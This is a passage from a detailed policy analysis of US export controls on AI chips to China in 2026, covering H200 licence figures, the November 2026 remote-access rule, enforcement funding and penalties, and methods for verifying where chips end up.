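Licensed sales to China made up only 2.2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. In the previous quarter, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

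These figures allow a rough count of the chips. Nvidia's total revenue in the earlier quarter was about $96.5 billion, so H200 sales to China were worth less than $1 billion. Nvidia had delivered none by May, so the total through 25 October was below $3.4 billion. The price per chip is uncertain, but $3.4 billion would buy about 135,000 H200s at $25,000 each, or 85,000 at $40,000 each. Some of the revenue may have come from other Hopper products.

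| | Chips | H100-equivalents, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold to China, 2024 to April 2025 | about 1.5 million | 220,000 |
| H200s that the cap would allow | just under 1 million | just under 1 million |
| H200s approved by 11 May 2026 | 579,868 | 580,000 |
| MI325Xs approved by 11 May 2026 | 300,000 | 396,000 |
| H200s that Nvidia sold to China by 25 October 2026 | at most 85,000 to 135,000, depending on price | the same |

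By dollar value, the licensed H200 trade was less than a fifth of the earlier H20 trade. In H100-equivalents it was at most about 60 per cent, because a dollar spent on H200s buys two to three times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s. AMD's deliveries would add to the total, but the company gave no figure when it responded to the committee's release, saying only that it complies with export law.

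Revenue is an imperfect guide to where chips are. Companies generally assign a sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters or receives the invoice. Chips that a Chinese company buys for a data centre in Malaysia may therefore count as Chinese revenue, while chips that a reseller in Singapore smuggles to Shanghai will not. Kress's figure covers only products licensed for China, which avoids part of this problem but leaves out everything that reached China without a licence.

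### The chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia's figures are hard to reconcile with an early November Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Kessler's July statement included Hong Kong, so nearly all of those chips would have had to arrive after mid-July. If Nvidia had sold them all in the quarter to 25 October, the $2.4 billion would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of any plausible price. At $25,000 each, they would have brought in $15 billion.

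Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong without yet recording a sale, or some of the stock may have come from other sellers. The sources may also have confused chips in storage with chips under licence, since 600,000 is close to the number of H200s that BIS had approved by May. Nvidia did not comment on the report. The revenue figure is better evidence, because a listed company can face legal action for misstating its sales.

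If the stockpile is real, it would hold almost three times the computing power of all the H20s sold before April 2025. It would also be a short drive from the mainland, and US licensing would no longer be what keeps the chips out.

### Beijing's limits on buying American chips

Chinese officials have restricted purchases since the summer of 2025, first of the H20 and then of the H200. Tang and Tran describe reports from early 2026 that Beijing was approving imports selectively, sometimes requiring buyers to also buy a minimum amount of Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio. Officials had also cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

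China is reluctant to buy American chips mainly because it does not want to depend on American technology. A company that builds its data centres and software around Nvidia's products finds it costly to switch later, and Washington could cut off the supply again. The American licence conditions may add to this reluctance. Tang and Tran argue that requirements to identify users raise counterintelligence concerns in the buyer's country and give it another reason to rely on its own chips.

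Beijing softened its policy somewhat in July 2026. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report by The Information relayed by AsiaOne. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

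Chinese demand for H200s persisted despite these limits. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Rising memory chip prices may account for some of the increase, but buyers would have had little reason to pay so much if they had easy access to several hundred thousand licensed H200s.

Chinese companies were also trying to buy chips that need no licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. At list prices, the orders are worth over $35 billion, about twice the value of all H20 sales. If the card stays below the TPP limit of 4,800, set in 2023 for chips not meant for data centres, 3 million of them would provide at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing could still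 restrict the cards, as it did the H20, but if Nvidia delivers them, they could bring China far more computing power than the H200 licences have.

It is unclear whether changes to US export controls since January 2025 have left China with more Nvidia chips than it would otherwise have had. If Washington had kept its H20 rules unchanged and sales had continued at their earlier pace, China would have bought more than 220,000 additional H100-equivalents in the 18 months to October 2026. It actually bought at most about 135,000 in licensed H200s, so on that assumption the changes reduced legal supply. But Beijing might have turned against the H20 anyway, in which case the H200 licences added chips that China would not have had. If Beijing allowed the imports, the approvals already granted would more than make up the difference.

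### The approval for New Matrix

Reports that the Commerce Department had approved a Chinese company with a vacant office come from a New York Times investigation of 7 November 2026 by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), which also appeared in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. The company, New Matrix, had permission to assemble H200s into servers. Its role was to handle chips on their way to users, though many short accounts call it a buyer.

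The reporters went to the company's registered address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. They found an empty building with wires hanging where the lights should have been, according to 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers said it had never appeared in their records. New Matrix was about 17 months old. Chinese company records linked its owner to a private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024, and later reports identified the fund as Wise Road. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund, but no government has confirmed this.

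An empty registered office is weak evidence by itself, since companies often register at one address and work at another. The ownership link and the lack of any visible business make it more troubling. The Times had already raised questions in September about Maginfra, another approved company. The documents Mast released show that both companies and a third, Aivres Systems, appeared on several Nvidia applications. The committee describes them as possible fronts for smuggling.

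The suspended affiliates rule might have blocked New Matrix, but only if listed companies owned at least half of it. Its reported connection to those companies is through its owner and may not amount to a stake that large.

The Commerce Department responded later that month, when the committee published the licence records. In a statement quoted by J News Network, it said that the January rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants who want case-by-case review. The statement did not address New Matrix or its office. Nvidia said that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AiSeek notes that the reporting gives no number of chips for New Matrix, so the case raises doubts about how carefully BIS checks the companies it approves but adds nothing to the count of chips that reached China.

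## Chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad

The licence records cover chips going to China, but a Chinese company can also train models on chips abroad. It can buy them through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia, or rent time on chips that someone else owns there, sending its data and receiving the trained model over a network. A licence requirement based only on a chip's destination would not prevent either.

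Chinese companies that use chips abroad avoid Beijing's restrictions on importing American chips, and may get better chips, such as B200s, than the H200s they can import under licence. BIS refuses licences to export B200s to China by default, but until November 2026 exporters could ship them to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia without a licence. However, Chinese companies that use chips abroad have to send their data there, and a change in American rules can cut off their supply.

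### How much computing power is involved

Public evidence on how much computing power Chinese companies own or rent abroad is poor. BIS gave no figure for rented computing power when it announced its remote access rule in November 2026. The best evidence concerns one company, Megaspeed of Singapore, which US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion.

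The $12 billion is more than three times the value of all the licensed H200s that Nvidia sold to China by late October 2026. At $40,000 a chip, it would buy 300,000 chips. But some of the money probably went on other equipment, and some of the chips may have ended up in China, where they would count as smuggled. The figure is better read as an upper limit for one company than as an estimate of the rental market, which has other suppliers.

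The November rule also sets a deadline for data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more computing power than it allows without a licence. The US government evidently believed that such data centres exist. But the limit is only 757 H100s, so their existence does little to narrow the range. Any count of the chips inside China therefore understates what Chinese companies can use, and nobody outside the companies and perhaps the two governments can say by how much.

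### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

The licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies dates from 17 November 2023. It also covers companies from Macau and from the other countries in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo.

Doubts about this requirement arose because BIS moved it to a different part of the regulations. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips. This made a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries largely redundant, so the rule folded it into the new one. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new compliance requirements. An exporter could take this to mean that the requirement for subsidiaries had lapsed too, and that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy chips on the same terms as any other company there.

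BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance explains that the requirement for subsidiaries was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce applied only to chips for companies without a Chinese headquarters or parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to industry confusion. Beijing criticised it as if it were a new restriction, but the lawyers cited by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, considered it mostly a clarification. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* likewise concludes that the 2023 requirement had stayed fully in force.

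BIS has the better legal argument. The Diffusion Rule moved the licence requirement only for chips in the stricter category, 3A090.a, and left it where it was for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. If there had been a gap, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for a B200, and it is hard to imagine that anyone intended that. The H200 rule of January 2026 also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want chips outside China, which would have been pointless if they needed no licence.

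Some exporters, however, may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence between May 2025 and May 2026, believing they no longer needed one. BIS allowed for this possibility in its guidance, where it told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using chips they already have, until further notice, and referred companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. It did not say how many chips might be involved. The written requirement for subsidiaries was about as strict in mid-2026 as in January 2025, but compliance may have been worse for a year in between.

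### Why renting needed no licence

Renting was a much clearer gap in the controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 saying export rules do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

The reasoning is that sending a chip abroad is an export, as is sending someone the code of a controlled program, but a customer who runs calculations on someone else's chip receives only the results. BIS took a similar view of software. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download the program or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

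Leaving remote rental out of the controls made sense as a reading of the word "export", but it fitted badly with the purpose of the 2022 controls, because a rented H100 trains a model just as well as one the developer owns. In January 2026, the H200 policy published in the Federal Register required buyers in China to screen their own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Yet a data centre in Malaysia could rent out chips much better than the H200 to Chinese companies without any general limit.

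Wiley concludes that, before November 2026, US controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries, but BIS may disagree. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS holds that some of those projects already broke the rules, their operators could be penalised for business that they and their lawyers thought was legal.

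### The rule of November 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap. Anyone who exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule controls the chip's movement to the data centre and does not declare that renting it out is an export. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so exporters can't avoid the requirement just by not asking.

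The requirement covers the chips in 3A090, the computers that contain them, and the related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. It continues to apply after the sale. Suppose a company in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and two years later gives a Chinese developer access to most of them. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, that change of use can itself require a licence, even if the chips now belong to someone who took no part in the original purchase.

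A seller also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. American export law normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts, under its *de minimis* provisions. That exemption doesn't apply if someone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for recommendation systems, the software that online shops use to pick products for shoppers and social media companies use to pick videos for users. Without it, Chinese companies with many foreign users would have trouble running ordinary services near those users. But the same chips can also train language models, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on checking what customers run.

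The rule probably does not cover data centres in the United States. The export regulations generally deal with movements to, between or within foreign countries, and BIS announced the rule in response to computing arrangements in third countries. A Chinese company might therefore still be able to rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia, though American officials would find it easier to get information from the operator in Virginia.

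### What 12 million TPP allows

Computing power is "significant" if the chips' combined TPP is more than 12,000,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip gives the largest number of those chips that a data centre could provide to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
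| MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 71 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

The threshold of 757 H100s is small for a large Chinese technology company but large for a start-up or a university. BIS's H200 approvals averaged about 42,000 chips per application, more than 50 times the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do the relevant arithmetic about as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s. A developer below the threshold could therefore train a model that would have been among the best in China two years earlier, but could not keep up with companies that use tens of thousands of chips.

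The threshold is based on the chips' combined computing power, not on how long the customer uses them. A customer who uses 750 H100s for a year gets five times as much computing as one who uses 7,500 for a week, but only the second customer exceeds the threshold.

A customer could also try to spread its rentals over many sites. The rule partly prevents this by adding up the computing power across "linked data centres", meaning facilities on a shared network that pool resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should restrict training more than inference. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so splitting the run over several sites would tend to link them. Requests to a finished model are independent, so a company could send them to ten separate data centres with 300 B200s each. BIS may accept that the rule restricts inference less, since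 its purpose, according to the text quoted by Johnson, is to hinder the training of advanced models.

It is unclear whether all of a data centre's Chinese customers count towards one total. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing power provided to "companies", which suggests that they do, but Wiley's refers to "an entity". If each customer had its own allowance, a data centre with 20 Chinese customers could provide them with about 15,000 H100s without a licence. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and how computing power is added up are key issues for industry comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

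### Data centres that already serve Chinese companies

A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence to continue. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

The penalty reflects the rule's legal basis. The chips are already in place and the operator may have no other ties to the United States, so BIS relies on the operator's need for more chips. Losing access to them is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand or to replace its H100s with newer models, but a much weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants and can earn more by keeping its Chinese customers. Such a company might also expect that BIS will not find out.

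How much computing power Chinese companies lose will depend on whether BIS grants the licences. If it approves most existing services, the rule will mainly give American officials a list of who rents what. That would still be an improvement on January 2025, when they had no general licence process for collecting one.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says this is because these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement deals with smuggling as well as renting, since officials can examine a buyer before the chips leave.

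Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without asking BIS for permission, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for approval. The exemption applies to the country requirement, so an American company that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers there should still need a licence under the data-centre provision.

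The security argument for preferring American companies is that they have more to lose from breaking US law and are easier for American investigators to reach. The preference also gives them a commercial advantage in five countries that want their own data centres. Stan reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, and that the Commerce Department could add offenders to the Entity List.

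The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for these five countries and most others from May 2025. Exporters instead had 18 months to ship without one, and many of the chips they delivered are presumably still running. The new requirement is stricter than the practice of January 2025 but covers far fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule would have, and buyers who want to avoid it can look for a country it doesn't cover.

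### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department ordered and wrote the rule together with the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The rule appeared amid a dispute between the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. In the week before the rule appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On 16 November, Donald Trump acknowledged the tension, suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, Commerce defended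 its record and said the investigation of Megaspeed dated to 2024.

The White House and the Treasury may have taken over a task that they thought Commerce was neglecting. The timing partly supports this, but the work had begun earlier. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* described a small group already working on the subject by August. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule, and that it could help the department answer its critics. If Commerce hoped for that, it was odd to announce that someone else had written the rule. The statement seems more like an attempt by BIS to distance itself from either the rule's content or the blame for its effect on the trade truce.

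BIS says it did not write the rule, but it will have a large say in how strictly the government applies it, because the Treasury normally takes no part in reviewing export licences.

### Reactions and the difficulty of enforcement

BIS issued the rule on the day that Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

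Industry's objections are mostly practical. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese companies from the rest. That would be expensive for a cloud provider that makes money by moving customers freely between machines. The provider also has to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists compliance costs, the choice of countries and the government's capacity to enforce the rule among the open questions.

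The doubts about enforcement are reasonable, because renting leaves less evidence than smuggling. An inspector can count a data centre's chips and check their serial numbers, but needs the operator's customer records to find out who is using them, and those may list only a broker in Singapore who resells the computing time. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a Chinese developer can hide behind an intermediary that has no formal parent in China. The rule may not cover a company that really moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent.

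Large customers are easier to catch than small ones. A company that rents 50,000 chips needs a big site, a lot of electricity and a contract that many people know about, and the operator probably depends on Nvidia for its next delivery. The rule is therefore likely to work best against the largest Chinese technology companies and the best-known data centres, which may well account for most of the rented computing power.

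### The Remote Access Security Act

In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export control law itself to remote access. He told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to access through the cloud, and that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026.

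Unlike the November rule, the act would give BIS authority over remote access, so BIS could regulate rentals directly, including rentals of chips that have been in the same data centre for years. BIS currently has to find an export, re-export or transfer of a chip before it can require a licence. An operator would also find it harder to argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers. Repealing the act would take another act of Congress, whereas a future administration could withdraw the November rule as quickly as this one issued it.

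Lawler's Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three chip bills in the December defence package. But Faisal says the package is also meant to deal with remote access, so Congress may enact some version of the restriction without passing Lawler's bill.

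## Enforcement records: staff, inspections, penalties and tracking

By most public measures, the United States was enforcing its export controls harder in 2026 than in January 2025. BIS had 23 per cent more money, it had fined a maker of chipmaking equipment about $252 million, and federal prosecutors had brought several large chip smuggling cases. The best evidence of easing is a claim by other departments that Commerce was slow to blacklist a suspected smuggler while Washington was protecting its trade truce with Beijing. None of this evidence shows what share of smuggled chips the government catches.

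### Money and staff

BIS pays for both licensing and enforcement from one budget. The table shows its funding by fiscal year, which starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | BIS funding | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $141 million | |
| 2023 | $191 million | +35% |
| 2024 | $191 million | 0 |
| 2025 | $191 million | 0 |
| 2026 | about $235 million | +23% |
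| 2027 | $450 million requested, not yet enacted | +91% if Congress agrees |

For 2026, the administration requested $303 million for BIS, and House appropriators agreed to all of it (Axios, 2025). Senate appropriators offered $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Trump signed the final law on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). It gave BIS about 40 per cent of the increase the administration had wanted.

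The request for 2027 is much larger. Commerce wants 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about $485,000 per new post. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, but the smuggling they would prevent is a better reason to hire them. Although one settlement in February 2026 exceeded the bureau's budget for the year, such settlements are rare, and there will be fewer violations to fine if more agents deter them.

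Congress has been receptive. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million, and a November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide $414 million. Neither had become law by early December. Congress had instead passed a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Agencies on stopgap funding generally keep spending at the previous year's rate, so the new agents can't have contributed to enforcement in 2026.

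Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write that even $450 million would not fully close the gap between the bureau's resources and its work. They also blame outdated technology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, first published their study, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

BIS has especially few staff abroad, where most diversion happens. It posts export control officers at a few American embassies to make end-use checks, visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. In 2023, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS made more than a thousand checks a year worldwide in 2022 and 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled good, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

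Checks inside China need the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage stalling. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on a warning list, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. That threat matters more now that BIS licenses H200s for use in China, because a visit is one of the few ways to find out what happened to the chips. Its credibility depends on Washington's willingness to list Chinese companies during a truce.

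### The largest penalties

Very large penalties over exports to China are too rare to show a year-to-year trend, but the second Trump administration has continued to impose them.

| Company | Settled | Amount | Buyer | Years of the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | $300 million | Huawei | 2020–2021 |
| TE Connectivity | August 2024 | $5.8 million | Companies tied to Chinese military programmes | 2015–2019 |
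| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | more than $140 million | A Chinese military university | 2015–2021 |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | about $252 million | SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker | 2021–2022 |

Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and also paid penalties. It had sold to the National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers American officials had linked to simulations of nuclear explosions. BIS fined Applied Materials for using its South Korean subsidiary to send chipmaking equipment to SMIC. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of leniency.

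All four companies broke restrictions on particular buyers, and none of the cases concerned AI chips. The settlements are evidence that BIS will punish well-known American companies, which keep good records and have a lot to lose. They provide little evidence of how well BIS can enforce the rules against a reseller in Malaysia that may dissolve before it is investigated.

### Why more cases can mean less enforcement

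The number of prosecutions depends on how much smuggling there is and on how likely smugglers are to be caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 smuggling rings operate in one year and investigators catch 5 of them. The next year there are 40 rings and investigators catch 8. Prosecutions have risen by 60 per cent, but a ring's chance of being caught has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent.

The counts are even harder to interpret because charges can come years after the exports began. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, according to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, so about 28 of the 34 months fell under the Biden administration. A Californian server dealer was arrested on similar charges in October 2026. Rajaraman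 and colleagues note that investigators in these cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 therefore partly reflect how weak enforcement was before January 2025. Likewise, if enforcement has eased since then, the violations missed as a result will not appear in the statistics until about 2028, if ever.

BIS chooses many of its end-use checks because something looks wrong, so the share that turn up a violation reflects how well it chooses targets rather than how common violations are. Checking a random sample of exported chips would be more informative. If inspectors picked 200 serial numbers at random and could not find 20 of the chips, that would suggest that about 10 per cent of all exported chips were missing. Repeating the sample each year would show whether diversion was growing, without guessing how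 many smugglers had gone undetected.

### Listings during the trade truce

Adding a company to the Entity List requires less evidence and much less time than prosecuting it, so the list is a better guide to current policy than prosecutions are. BIS added 140 Chinese entities in December 2024 and 25 in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Trump administration added more than 50 in March 2025 and 23 in September. This was slower than the pace in Biden's last weeks, but BIS was still making substantial additions until shortly before the truce.

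The dispute is about what happened afterwards. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and War (Defense) departments and the US Trade Representative had for months supported listing Megaspeed of Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). The committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote, so if Bessent is right, supporters of the listing may have had enough votes. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes its decisions, which gives Commerce ways to delay. Bessent did not say that anyone had called a vote.

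Commerce and the Justice Department say they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, which may be an innocent reason for not listing it, because a public listing can warn a suspect to destroy evidence or move its chips. But Megaspeed already had a warning in June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to it after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of the equipment. Secrecy was probably less useful after the cutoff, and a listing would have stopped other American suppliers and resellers as well.

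Trump has suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid trouble with China. BIS also openly suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for Chinese concessions, which shows that the administration was willing to bargain with export restrictions. Together with Bessent's account, this makes it likely that the truce delayed at least some action. However, Bessent's account concerns only one company, and he was openly quarreling with Commerce when he gave it.

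### The demand for Lutnick's testimony

Congress wants Lutnick to explain the delay. He agreed in November to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, then withdrew. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was ready to compel him to appear, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Scott also ordered the preservation of documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro.

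The White House relented within a day. The new session was at first to be private, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*. On 3 December the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick would testify voluntarily and in public on 17 December.

Lawmakers also want to know whether Nvidia influenced the federal investigators. According to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026), Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce. Other members have talked of taking away Lutnick's authority over export controls, withholding money from his department or removing him from office. A White House official replied that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary", which does not explain the delay. Democrats take control of both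 chambers in January 2027, so the inquiry is unlikely to end with one hearing.

### What an exporter has to know

Much of the argument about Nvidia's responsibility depends on what the company knew. A company that ships a controlled chip without the required licence can be fined even if it made an honest mistake. If it sells the chip lawfully and a later owner smuggles it, the company is liable only if it had "knowledge" that this would happen.

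Avellar and Grunewald explain how BIS applies the regulations' definition of knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. An exporter must ask questions when there is a "red flag", such as an order far bigger than the customer could use. It may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about their plans.

Huang was the only witness at *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That may be true, but a seller that sincerely believes a customer is honest can still be liable if it has seen enough red flags.

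Sellers can easily avoid knowing who ends up with the chips because of how the trade is structured. Nvidia sells chips directly, through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and through a few big distributors. The distributors mostly supply a great many resellers around the world. Each seller usually knows only its own customer and perhaps that customer's customer. American law also applies to foreign resellers, but the Justice Department generally has to get them into custody, often by extradition, to punish them criminally.

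### Checking chips and customers

If sellers don't have to know where chips go after a resale, somebody else has to find out. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to do this that they think could work within about a year, rating how mature each one is and how hard it would be to evade. The ratings are their own judgement rather than test results, and they give a dollar figure for only one method.

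| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Cost or burden | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Much of the review can be automated | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Labour-intensive and costly | Staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Cheaper than a visit | Synthetic video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Cheaper than a visit | Staging |
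| Random recall of chips | New | High | Storage and trained staff at embassies | Swapped serial numbers |
| Location checks by signal delay | New | High | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Blind until chips are installed |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Resource-intensive unless automated | No use after the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Needs a system of accredited auditors | Exporters may leave customers out |
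| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Needs local expertise | Front companies |
| Audits of rented computing power | New | Medium | Needs access to a cloud provider's records | Customers can use several providers |

The high rating for on-site inspection looks generous. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case set up non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check identities against a list sent in advance, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment runs. Those precautions would have made the alleged deception much harder, but they make each visit slower and require inspectors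 with technical training.

Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped to a customer over the years, but these don't show what should be there today. Its rules don't generally require buyers to keep inventory logs, though it does require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres approved under its "validated end user" programme.

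Under one new proposal, the random recall, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The deadline is meant to be too short to bring a chip back from China. The method would work best when a company had diverted a large share of its chips. If a company had diverted 10 per cent of a large stock, 30 random requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had diverted 1 per cent, the chance would be only 26 per cent.

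Owners would complain about having to remove chips from working servers, although data centres already do this when chips fail. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The greater obstacle is that BIS has no central register of who owns which chip, and would have to build one before it could select chips at random.

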